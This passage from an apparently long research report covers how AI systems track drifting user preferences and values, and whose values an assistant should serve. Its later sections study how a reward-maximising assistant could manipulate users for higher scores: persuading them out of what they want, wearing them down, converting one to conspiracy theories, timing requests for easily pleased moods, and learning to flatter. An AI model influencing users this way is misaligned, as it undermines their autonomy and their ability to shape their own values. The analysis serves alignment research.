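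Newer benchmarks use other kinds of records. *DynamicMem* (2026) uses app logs to test memory systems at five quarterly checkpoints, and gives credit only if they have replaced the values that no longer hold. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) starts from over a million real social-media engagements by 200 people. But it covers only 30 days, in which few people's preferences are likely to change for good. Software also infers those preferences from what people did on the platforms, so if someone stopped watching cooking videos halfway through the month, the records can't show whether she had lost interest in cooking or gone on holiday.

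## Methods for asking again and updating the model

When someone stops watching cooking videos, they may have lost interest or may be on holiday. An assistant can ask which, but each question takes the user's time, and the answer will be noisy. A developer has to decide when to ask and how much a new answer should change the old estimate.

### Three ways to ask again

A system can ask on a schedule, ask after it detects an event, or pick up what it needs from ordinary conversation.

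| | Burden | Main bias | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | High, because most questions come when nothing has changed | Repeated questions can affect answers, and busy users stop replying | Slow changes that nobody mentions |
| After an event | Lower, because questions come when change is likely | Users may look for a change because the system asked about one | Sudden changes that follow a visible event |
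| Through conversation | Almost none | The result depends on what the user happens to talk about | Changes the user mentions or hints at |

Only a schedule fits the design rules for measuring drift, because it repeats the same questions at known intervals whether or not anything has happened. Yun and colleagues set aside 20 minutes for their 57-item values questionnaire and three open questions, so answering them monthly would take Joan four hours a year. Two items a day would cover the questionnaire in a month and spread it over many moods, but the answers would then come from different days.

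A system that asks only after events can't measure how much a user's values would have changed without them. The 13-week survey of everyday preferences has the same limitation. Asking a few questions at random times would give the system a basis for comparison.

### Asking after an event

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, describe BITE, a browser extension that asks people to reconsider a chatbot's answer once they have had a chance to use it. It works like this:

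1. The user talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A separate language model checks whether the conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework.
2. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer on several five-point scales, including accuracy, relevance and trust.
3. BITE then checks the emails that the user opens in Gmail for one that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation.
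4. A matching email triggers a second pop-up, which shows the old conversation and asks whether the user would now rate it differently.
5. The pop-up also asks for permission to share the browsing history between the two ratings. Until the user agrees, that history stays on their computer.

Someone who asked a chatbot for cheap destinations might get the second pop-up when a booking confirmation arrives by email, but the matching rule could easily miss the connection. BITE divides the number of different words the two texts share by the number that appear in either, and the result has to exceed 0.5. If the conversation has 200 different words and the email has 80, the score can't exceed 0.4, even if the conversation contains every word of the email.

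Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the changes were for the worse:

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
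| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory, and the p-values support that caution. If the 29 falls in clarity were independent, they would be overwhelming evidence of a decline. But the Wilcoxon signed-rank test usually gives a p-value of 0.068 when only four pairs of numbers differ, all in the same direction, so the analysis probably used one figure per participant. That would be sensible, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it leaves at most eight data points. And with five independent tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 even if nothing has changed.

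The trial also had no comparison group. Nobody gave a second rating after the same delay without a matching email, so trust may have fallen because people used the advice, because time passed or because they were asked twice. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree with her.

Even a larger trial of this kind would measure revised judgments of answers, not changed values. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. She lowered her rating because the answer turned out to be wrong, and she presumably cared about accuracy just as much before. Ratings collected straight after a conversation may therefore be poor evidence of what people want when building user models, because users haven't yet tried the advice.

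### Reading values from conversation

Conversation requires the least effort from the user. Yun and colleagues instructed their chatbot to be a curious friend, without mentioning values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages over 24 days, and a language model then filled in the values questionnaire for them using only these conversations.

Its ratings matched the participants' own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses on a six-point scale would match exactly at least 17% of the time, and would come within one point about 44% of the time if people used every rating equally often. Always guessing a popular rating would probably do better than random guessing, so the improvement over a simple guess is modest.

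Accuracy also varied between values. For freedom of thought, 74.6% of the ratings came within one point, but chance-corrected agreement was 0.01. Much like the digital twins, the model came close to most people's ratings without distinguishing between people. Chance-corrected agreement was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

Besides overstating autonomy and understating tradition, the model tended to understate power. It also treated values that participants hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One man rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. The model also cited another participant's cheap kebab as evidence that he didn't care about wealth.

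Yun and colleagues describe only one round of the questionnaire, and the model made one estimate from the whole month's conversations, so the study couldn't detect drift. If a participant's values had shifted halfway through, the shift would have looked like a model error. A follow-up could give the questionnaire at the start and end of several months and make a separate estimate from each month's messages.

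Mistaking silence for a change in values would be especially harmful in such a study. If Joan discussed national security during an election and then stopped, the model could record that she values it less. Conversation is probably more useful for noticing a possible change, which one direct question could then check.

### How far should a new answer move the estimate?

Suppose Joan rates how much explanation she wants from 1 to 7. The system's estimate is 2, she hasn't answered for 12 weeks, and now she says 5. A Kalman filter calculates how far to move towards the new answer, using three quantities:

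- The uncertainty is the expected squared error of the current estimate. Here it was 0.25 after her last answer.
- The drift variance is how much uncertainty each week adds because her preference may have changed. Here it is 0.05.
- The answer noise is the variance of her answers around her true preference. Here it is 0.5.

*Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) describes the filter's two phases, predict and update. In the first, the estimate stays at 2 but the uncertainty grows with the silence:

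0.25 + 12 × 0.05 = 0.85

In the second, the new answer gets a weight that depends on how uncertain the estimate has become:

weight = uncertainty / (uncertainty + answer noise) = 0.85 / 1.35 = 0.63

The estimate moves 63% of the way from 2 to 5, to 3.9, and the uncertainty falls to 0.31. If the system had assumed that preferences never change, the uncertainty before the update would still have been 0.25, and the estimate would have moved only 33% of the way, to 3.0.

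*A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (Gultekin and Paisley, 2015) applies this idea to film ratings. The model represents each user and each film as a point that can move over time, and the uncertainty about a point grows with the time since its last rating. If the drift variance is zero, the estimates settle on fixed points. The model can learn the drift variance from the data, which is useful because a developer won't know it in advance.

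Broad values need a much smaller drift variance. The Dutch panel suggests a true stability of at least about 0.98 per year. If people's true scores have a variance of 1.62, as in an earlier example, the change over a year has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.98) × 1.62 = 0.065, or about 0.00125 a week. After 12 weeks without an answer, the uncertainty would rise only from 0.25 to 0.265, and a new answer would get a weight of 0.35. A system that used the same drift variance for Joan's values as for her preferred answer length would revise its estimate of her values too much whenever she answered on a bad evening.

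The filter can also understate its uncertainty. It would treat five answers from the same foggy drive home as independent and cut the uncertainty from 0.85 to 0.09, so it would be safer to average them and count them as one answer. If people mostly fluctuate around a fixed level, as the panels suggest, the estimate should move back towards that level during a long gap between answers.

### Sudden changes

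The Kalman filter assumes that preferences change a little at a time, but Joan's wish for short answers disappeared the day she changed jobs. If a preference jumps from 2 to 5 after the filter's estimated uncertainty has become small, the filter needs several new answers from the user before its estimate gets close to 5.

Change-point detection looks for such jumps. The version developed by Adams and MacKay in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) estimates how long it has been since the last change. This "run length" either grows by one with each new observation or drops to zero (*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals*, 2023). The method calculates a probability for each possible run length, so it can indicate that a change may have happened without treating it as certain.

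Suppose the system is fairly sure that Joan's preference is still 2 (an uncertainty of 0.1). Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each week of a sudden change, after which any rating from 1 to 7 is equally likely. If she answers 4, the probability that her preference has changed rises to about 14%. If she answers 5, it rises to about 91%, because ordinary noise would hardly ever produce a 5.

A mistaken click could also produce a 5. If 2% of her answers are random clicks, the probability that the 5 reflects a change falls to 48%. On a second question, another 5 would raise that probability to about 99%, and a 2 would lower it to about 1%.

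Researchers judge these detectors by how often they raise false alarms and how long they take to detect a real change. Without further information, a developer can reduce false alarms only by accepting longer delays, and vice versa. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that an outlier can trigger a false alarm in some detectors.

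A known event can justify a higher starting estimate that a person's values have changed. If Joan has just mentioned a new job, the system could raise its estimate from 2% to 8% before she answers, roughly the share of large moves among ratings tied to an event in the 13-week survey. Her answer of 4 would then imply a 40% chance of a change instead of 14%. A 40% chance justifies asking a second question but not deleting the old note.

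Adams and MacKay assume that what comes after a change is independent of what came before. This assumption could fit the length of Joan's answers, but it fits her values poorly, because someone who comes to care less about tradition will rarely end up at a random point on the scale.

### Giving old ratings less weight

Systems that train parameters on a person's choices can also allow for change, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not account for when each choice was made. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers without first building a separate scoring function. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it than it was before training.

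Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, changed this with a discount. Their method minimises

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

P is the usual preference formula applied to these scores, T is the present, t is when the person made the choice, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The newest choices, from one step ago, have a weight of 1. With a weekly discount of 0.95, a choice 12 weeks older than the newest has a weight of 0.95¹² = 0.54, and one a year older has a weight of 0.07.

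The benefit and the cost are easiest to see with simple averages. Suppose that every week for a year, Joan has rated how much explanation she wants. In one case, her true preference jumped twelve weeks ago from 2 to 5. In the other, it never changed, and her answers varied only because of noise.

| Weekly discount | Estimate if she changed from 2 to 5 | What 52 answers are worth if she didn't change |
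|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 52 answers |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 34 answers |
| 0.80 | 4.8 | 9 answers |

The stronger discount follows the change well, but if nothing has changed, it discards more than four fifths of the information. Discounting doesn't show which case applies, so the developer has to know roughly how fast people change before choosing the discount.

A Kalman filter makes the same trade-off. If Joan answered every week, the filter in the earlier example would eventually give each new answer a weight of 0.27, and the weight of older answers would be multiplied by 0.73 each week. A weekly discount of 0.95 would suit a drift variance of about 0.0013, which is close to the estimate for broad values but far too low for Joan's preference.

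Son and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, using simulated changes in preferences. In one test, the training choices shifted gradually from the opinions of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted method predicted the latest choices correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods without a discount. Adding the date to the prompt of an ordinary DPO model made little difference. In other tests, the labels switched suddenly from one automatic judge to another. Discounting helped by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch was strong and recent.

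These conditions favoured discounting. Son and colleagues describe the two methods as equally good when the judges disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, and few people reverse that many of their preferences. In one set of tests with sudden changes, they also calculated the discount from the date of the change, which a real system wouldn't know.

They also found that discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same, and concluded that it is safe when nobody knows whether preferences are drifting. That may be true for large datasets. They had 10,000 pairs over 100 time steps, and a discount of 0.95 leaves the equivalent of about 3,850 pairs. PRISM participants gave only about 46 ratings each, so a model of one person has far less data to lose.

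Their theory also suggests that learning preferences takes more data when they drift. With n choices, the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods when preferences are fixed. Halving the limit would take 16 times as much data instead of four times.

### When is another question worth it?

The Kalman filter also gives a rule for when to ask. A new answer is expected to reduce the squared error of the estimate by

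uncertainty² / (uncertainty + answer noise)

For Joan's preferred amount of explanation, this is 0.08 just after an answer and 0.54 after 12 silent weeks. The system should ask if

expected uses × cost of error × reduction in squared error > cost of asking

Suppose the assistant expects to use this preference 20 times before it next asks, each point of squared error wastes four seconds of Joan's time per use, and a question takes ten seconds of her time, including the interruption. After 12 weeks, asking would save her about 43 seconds, well over the ten it takes, so the assistant should ask. Just after an answer, asking again would save her only about 7 seconds, so it should not.

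With these figures, a question becomes worth asking after about a week and a half. If the assistant expected to use the preference only twice, it would take 28 weeks. For a value that has a drift variance of 0.00125 a week and that the assistant uses 20 times, it would take a little over a year. Waiting past that point can still be better, because one answer then covers more drift.

Asking a question is also pointless if the answer wouldn't change what the system does. Joan's view of tradition probably doesn't affect how the assistant should summarise a contract. But if she once mentioned a nut allergy, the assistant should check before it plans a meal, even if its note is almost certainly right, because a mistake could seriously harm her.

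The costs will be guesses at first, but the system can check its assumptions about drift. After 12 weeks without a question, the squared gap between its estimate and Joan's new answer should average 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35. If the gaps are consistently larger than expected after long intervals but not after short ones, her preferences are drifting faster than assumed, and the system should ask more often. If they are larger than expected after both, her answers are noisier than assumed.

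### Consent and corrections

Better timing usually requires more data about the user. BITE could ask at a relevant moment only because it read people's emails, and discounting older ratings requires a date for each one. BITE's consent step limits what leaves the computer. The researchers receive browsing history only for a particular event, and only if the user agrees at the time. Three of the eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

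Conversations raise a further problem because people reveal values without meaning to. In Yun and colleagues' study, 70% of participants said they didn't feel uneasy seeing their conversations analysed, but 85% worried about companies building value profiles. Participants also mentioned details about people who had never agreed to take part, such as a mother's politics and a roommate's habits. Yun and colleagues argue that people should be able to see, limit and revoke what a system infers about them.

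Users should also have the right to correct the record, but how a system shows it to them can affect what they say. When the model underrated one man's concern for national stability, he read its explanation and began to doubt his own answer. It would be safer to ask Joan for her view before showing her the system's guess, and then to show her the messages behind it so she can judge them.

The correction form should let the user mark a note about her as "this was never true" or "this is no longer true". If the note was never true, the system should remove it from her history, because otherwise it would record a change that didn't happen and overestimate how fast her values change. If the note is no longer true, the system should keep the old version, with a date, as evidence of change, unless she wants it deleted. In both cases, the system should also review anything it inferred from the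 note.

Corrections are harder to apply to trained parameters. Until someone retrains the model, the system could add Joan's correction to every prompt and give it priority over what the model learned. However, the HorizonBench results suggest that a model may still choose the wrong reply after a user has stated a change outright.

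## Whose values to serve when they change, and when the assistant changes them

Even a system that asks people at the right moments and weighs their answers correctly has to decide which answers to act on. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for fast food. A few weeks later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. The assistant can't follow both of her requests.

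Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) complicate this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She now eats burgers without guilt and is happy with her assistant, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

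### A user whose values can move

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process. It has states of the world, actions, probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the user's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything about her that affects how she judges a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world:

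P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

In an invented case, an assistant has ten sessions with Joan, who wants to understand the contracts she reviews. She values each session in which it explains a contract to her at 1. The assistant could instead spend one session persuading her that understanding contracts is a waste of time. That session would be worth 0 to her, but afterwards she would be content with ready-made verdicts, which are easy to produce, and would value each at 2. A verdict without an explanation is worth 0 by her original values, and an explanation is worth 0 by her new ones.

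| What the assistant does | By the values she holds at each moment | By her original values | By the new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains for ten sessions | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Persuades her once, then gives nine verdicts | 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 | 0 | 18 |

Persuading Joan scores 18, against 10 for not persuading her, if the values she holds at each moment count. If her original values count, it scores 0 against 10. Better measurement wouldn't help choose between these two standards, because she sincerely values the verdicts at 2 and asking her again every month would only confirm it.

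Over H sessions, persuading her yields a total reward of 2(H − 1) and explaining yields H, so persuasion yields more when there are three or more sessions. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the user's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises the sum of moment-to-moment rewards and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

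Even if we treat θ as part of the state and write a single reward function, someone still has to decide whether that function scores a verdict by the values Joan has when she receives it or by those she had before.

### Eight ways to score a changing user

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give an assistant, and try them out on small invented cases. Three of the cases show most of the difficulty:

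- Bob's assistant can show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. As he is now, he values being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he would value them at 100 and −100.
- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. If the assistant pushes him into it, he will come to hate it. (The case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit.)
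- Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want a nudge to exercise, but after one she would have more energy and be glad of it. Her numbers are the same as Bob's.

| Whose evaluation counts | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Push Derek into poetry? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current self, added up over time | Yes | No | Yes |
| The current self, for the next step only | No | Yes | No |
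| The current self, but the assistant may not alter how the user's values develop | No | No | No |
| The initial self | No | Yes | No |
| The final self | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Yes |
| The selves the user would have been without the assistant | No | Yes | No |
| One self that the developer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Every self the user could become | No | No | No |

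Scoring by the current self rewards a system for persuading Joan, even though it seems respectful to let the person who lives through a moment judge it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to invest in changing her, but it is still rewarded for influence that works immediately. Clickbait earns a click today and reduces trust later, and a system that ignores later steps doesn't account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. So a developer can't make a system safe just by shortening or lengthening its horizon.

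Forbidding any effect on how the user's values develop is safe but very restrictive. In most of the cases Carroll and colleagues consider, the only option left is to do nothing. Even Joan's explanations might break the rule, since someone who understands contracts better may start to care about them more.

The initial self is the closest match for a user model built from a single snapshot. Serving that self gives the right answer for Joan, but it can also lock people in. If the snapshot was taken while Bob believed the conspiracy theories, the assistant would keep showing them to him and try to win him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not help, because Bob would repeat that he wants to see the theories. Re-elicitation therefore can't protect users from a system that shapes the answers it later collects. Serving the initial self can also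 change the user, as in Derek's case, where the assistant fulfils his ambition and leaves him miserable.

A plausible reason to score by the final self is that people often judge better in hindsight. Standard chatbot training is similar, because raters compare answers after reading them. A rater persuaded by a bad answer will approve of it, which may be one reason chatbots flatter. Of the eight objectives, this one gives the assistant the most freedom to influence people, because the only judge is the person it has changed.

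The remaining objectives use the values of other selves. Using the values Joan would have had at each point without the assistant allows her to develop, but doesn't reward the assistant for helping her develop further than she would have alone. The assistant would also still push Derek into poetry. Choosing one self as the authority works if the developer chooses well, but that still leaves the developer to decide whose values to serve.

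Carroll and colleagues propose weighing several selves by considering only policies that every self the user could become rates at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing. From these, the assistant chooses a policy for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. They acknowledge that this often permits only inaction, as it does for Diana.

The rule can also permit too much. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to both the original and the persuaded Joan. Ten explanations are worth 10 to the original Joan and 0 to the persuaded one, while ten verdicts without any persuasion are worth 0 to the original and 20 to the persuaded one. Both options pass because neither makes either Joan worse off than having no assistant, and the rule can't choose between them. It rejects persuading Joan first only because that uses up a session, leaving nine verdicts worth 0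 and 18. An assistant could therefore follow the rule by giving only verdicts, even though Joan wants explanations.

In all of these cases, we assume that we can add up rewards over time and compare them between selves. Bob's example shows why this assumption is hard to defend. If he knew that the assistant maximised the sum, he could report −10,000 instead of −100 to prevent his conversion. The believer he might become could then report 10,000 in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

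Under the formalism, Diana's tiredness also counts as a different set of values, although in this report's terms it is a fluctuation, not drift. In the panel surveys, most changes in people's answers were temporary. An assistant might therefore earn a higher score without giving Joan new values, by learning to approach her on evenings when she is easily pleased.

### What makes a change legitimate?

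Most people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. Their numbers are identical, so no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. The assistant would also need to know something about how the change happens.

People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change, so it isn't sensible to rule out all influence. Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, asks whether the influence damages a person's ability to take part in developing her own values. By that test, it matters whether Joan could see what the assistant was doing, check what it told her, and refuse.

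Suppose the assistant tells Joan, truthfully, that a senior lawyer rechecks every contract she approves. She thinks it over and decides she no longer needs the explanations. Suppose instead that the assistant makes its explanations longer and duller until she gives up on them. Both cases could produce the same 18 points and the same sincere answers on a questionnaire. A developer could tell them apart only with a record of what the assistant did, so a developer who wants to check for illegitimate change has to keep the conversations, or at least an account of them, as well as the scores.

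Systems can change people by accident, so looking for a bad motive would not be enough. Carroll and colleagues define influence by its result, so a policy influences the user if her values develop differently than they would have without the system. An assistant that always answers Joan in one line might leave her with less patience for long documents, though nobody designed it to.

### Do assistants change their users?

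Measuring influence in this sense requires knowing how people would have changed without the assistant. A randomised experiment can estimate that for a group of people if it includes a control group with no assistant.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran one of the larger experiments on personalisation. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers assigned them at random to three versions:

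- The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

People did notice the personalisation, rating both personalised versions as knowing them much better than the control version did. But most changes over the week were similar in all three groups. Closeness to the chatbot, which participants rated by choosing among seven pictures, rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 over the study. Participants also found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the days passed. By the end, they were more willing to accept that people share intimate information with AI systems (up 0.74 points), have friendships with them (0.47) or turn to them for emotional support (0.45).

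Akbulut and colleagues attribute these shared changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every group talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell what would have happened without one. Answering the same questions five times may have affected people's answers. The topics also changed, from the ingredients of a healthy relationship on the first day to an old hurt on the fourth. Talking about an old hurt is likely to feel more intimate whoever the listener is, so some of the rise in self-disclosure may come from the order of the topics.

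After the first session, people in both personalised groups said they were less likely to act on the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But the memory version had no memories yet on the first day and, as they acknowledge in a footnote, differed from the control version only in its instructions. The wording of those instructions is therefore a more likely explanation for most of the memory group's gap. In the survey group, roughly half of the gap had closed by the fifth day.

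The memory version also led people to share more personal details as the week went on, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. A system that remembers its users may therefore also collect more personal information for its user models.

More worryingly, Akbulut and colleagues report that participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice in the control and memory groups, but not in the survey group. However, the figures they give compare advisers and groups after the study and don't show the size of any fall. After the study, participants were also more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, by 0.62 points after adjusting for how comfortable they had been before. But the question about chatbots had changed, from one that mentioned ChatGPT and Gemini as examples to one about the chatbot participants had just used for five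 days.

None of this shows a change in values. Akbulut and colleagues asked everyone to rate Schwartz's ten values, but only in the first questionnaire, where the answers helped build the descriptions for the survey version. Over time, they mainly measured how people saw the chatbot, whether they would take its advice, and which uses of AI they thought acceptable. Repeating the ten value ratings at the end would have taken a couple of minutes.

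Other trials have the same gap. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 longitudinal trial, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, which had some effect on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no measurable effect on social and emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool. Another trial, led by Lujain Ibrahim, found that people who used a flattering chatbot over time became less satisfied with human company. The longer trials that Mitchell and colleagues reviewed also mostly tracked outcomes such as loneliness. These outcomes matter, but they don't measure changes in values, since someone can become lonelier or fonder of a chatbot without caring any more or less about tradition.

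A trial of whether an assistant changes people's values would need a group without an assistant, value measurements before and after, and a follow-up some months later to see whether any change lasted. It would also need to be large. Akbulut and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four times the average change that Edelmann and colleagues found over ten years. A trial of that size could therefore miss an effect larger than the average ten-year change.

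Averages across users might not reveal the assistant's influence, because an assistant that makes each user easier to satisfy could push Joan towards security and Karl away from it. Researchers would do better to test whether each person moved towards valuing what the assistant could most easily provide.

### Which self should the assistant serve?

The evidence on influence is still thin, but developers have to decide what an assistant does when a user's values appear to have changed. The simplest policy is to follow the user's latest values. Joan has to live with the results, and a system that overrules her because of something she said last year treats her like a child. The policy also lets people grow. Someone who has given up a prejudice, for example, shouldn't have to argue with an assistant that remembers it.

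Following Joan's latest answer is hard to improve on for choices like the length of a reply or a restaurant, because mistakes do little harm and she can correct them. It works less well for broad values, where her latest answer may reflect a bad evening. It also doesn't protect her from influence, because the assistant adopts her new values no matter who changed them.

### Values she would endorse on reflection

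Some philosophers have long given authority to the judgments people would make if they were calm, impartial and fully informed. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed that an AI system should aim at what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. This idea explains our reactions to Bob and Diana better than any of the formulas. We suspect that a better-informed Bob would reject the conspiracy theories and that a rested Diana would be grateful for the nudge.

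Nobody can interview the fully informed Joan. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system would have to infer her views from the real Joan's biased answers, and that no method can learn both people's biases and their true preferences from behaviour without further assumptions. The assistant would be guessing, and it could use the guess to override what Joan says. She would also have trouble proving the guess wrong, since the assistant could treat any objection as a sign that she hadn't reflected enough.

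A developer could build a more modest version. The assistant could ask Joan again when she is rested, give her the relevant facts, and show her how it has tried to influence her. If she still prefers verdicts after reading the conversation in which it talked her out of explanations, that is much better evidence than her monthly rating. It isn't proof, because the persuasion may also have changed what she thinks of being persuaded.

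### A vote among past, present and future selves

Some decisions last so long that the person who makes them is only one of those affected. When Joan chooses a pension at 35, the 70-year-old who will live on it may care about quite different things. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's selves at different times rather like a group that has to decide together. Each self has its own view of how good an option is, and the decision depends on a weighted average:

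value of an option = sum of (weight of each self × how much that self values the option)

Unlike a policy of following only Joan's latest values, this gives the 70-year-old a say without letting her decide everything, and it can also give some weight to commitments Joan made when she was younger.

But the answer depends on the weights and on how we compare the selves' scores. In the ten-session example, let *w* be the weight of the persuaded Joan and 1 − *w* that of the original. Persuading her is better if

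18*w* > 10(1 − *w*)

which holds once *w* is above 0.36. If the persuaded Joan is simply more generous with her ratings, and we halve them to allow for that, *w* has to be above 0.53. Nothing in Joan's answers tells us which scale is right.

Pettigrew's method is meant for a person choosing for herself, and it becomes riskier when an assistant chooses for her. If the assistant persuades Joan, it creates a self who will approve of what it did, and the method gives weight to that self's values. The assistant could give weight only to selves that would have existed without its influence, but then it could never count the gratitude of someone it had taught to enjoy music.

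### Her own rules for change

Joan could instead say how her values may change. She might let the assistant argue with her if it says it is doing so, but not let it wear her down. Carroll and colleagues similarly propose letting reward functions evaluate the move from one set of values to another. Joan would then judge the persuasion itself as well as its results. Bob and Diana, whose other numbers are identical, could differ here if he forbade his conversion and she invited her nudges.

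Joan's rule against being persuaded would have to be a limit on what the assistant may do, whatever it would gain. Suppose her objection instead enters the sum as a one-off penalty. Over ten sessions, persuasion earns 18 and explaining earns 10, so the penalty has to exceed 8 to make explaining the better choice. Over 100 sessions, persuasion earns 198 and explaining earns 100, so the penalty has to exceed 98. Any fixed penalty is outweighed if the assistant expects to serve her for long enough.

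Rules can go wrong too. Alice may have told the assistant to refuse her requests for fast food on a day when she was frightened about her health. If she can never cancel that rule, she is bound by a decision she may no longer agree with, and if she can cancel it at any moment, she will do so at the first craving. A reasonable compromise is for her cancellation to take effect the next morning unless she withdraws it. An hour-long craving then can't overturn the rule, but a lasting change of mind can. The delay won't stop an assistant from arguing against the rule every evening, so the rule should also forbid that.

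### When someone's choices become simpler

These positions imply different advice about a pattern Keswani and colleagues found in the kidney study, where people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Suppose that in his first session Karl weighs five features of the patients equally. By his fifth session, he considers only how many years of life each patient would gain and how long each has waited.

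Keswani and colleagues measure this kind of change with entropy:

complexity = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of a person's decisions that each feature accounts for. Karl's complexity falls from ln 5 = 1.61 to ln 2 = 0.69. It would fall by the same amount whether he had become tired of reading eight lines about each patient or had concluded that a patient's drinking and criminal record shouldn't count.

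If the system follows Karl's latest values, it adopts the two-feature rule whether he changed his mind or was only tired. If he was tired, it has turned a shortcut into a moral principle. Averaging his five sessions protects against one tired evening, but it would keep counting criminal records for some time after he had decided they were irrelevant. A rule of his own, such as telling the system to ignore answers he gives in a hurry, would help only if he had thought to make one. For a decision about who gets a kidney, the best guide is what he would endorse on reflection, because other people will live with the result and can reasonably expect him to stand by his reasons.

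Finding out what he would endorse takes evidence that his choices alone don't contain. Besides looking for signs of tiredness within each session, researchers could try several fairly cheap tests:

- Give Karl ten pairs after a week's rest instead of sixty. If the missing features return, he was probably tired. If he still ignores them, a settled judgment is more likely.
- Show him two patients who differ only in their criminal record. A tired person can spot a single difference easily and may well act on it. Someone who has decided that crimes shouldn't matter would have no preference, so the system should let him answer "no difference".
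- Assign some participants to short sessions and others to long ones at random. If choices become simpler mainly in the long sessions, fatigue is the likely cause across the group, though that wouldn't settle Karl's case.
- Show him earlier choices that his new rule would reverse, without telling him which answer came first, and ask him which he stands by and why.

There is a third possible explanation if Karl has been using an assistant between sessions. Someone who considers two features is easier to predict than someone who considers five, so a system rewarded for predicting him correctly gets more reward when he simplifies. It might have learned to present patients in a way that encourages him to do so. Comparing people who used the assistant with people who didn't would show whether it tends to have that effect, and the record of Karl's conversations might show how.

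Until that evidence is in, the system can keep both versions of Karl's rule. For many pairs of patients, the two versions will give the same answer, so it doesn't matter which is right. Where they differ, the system should ask him early in a session, before it tells him what either version predicts.
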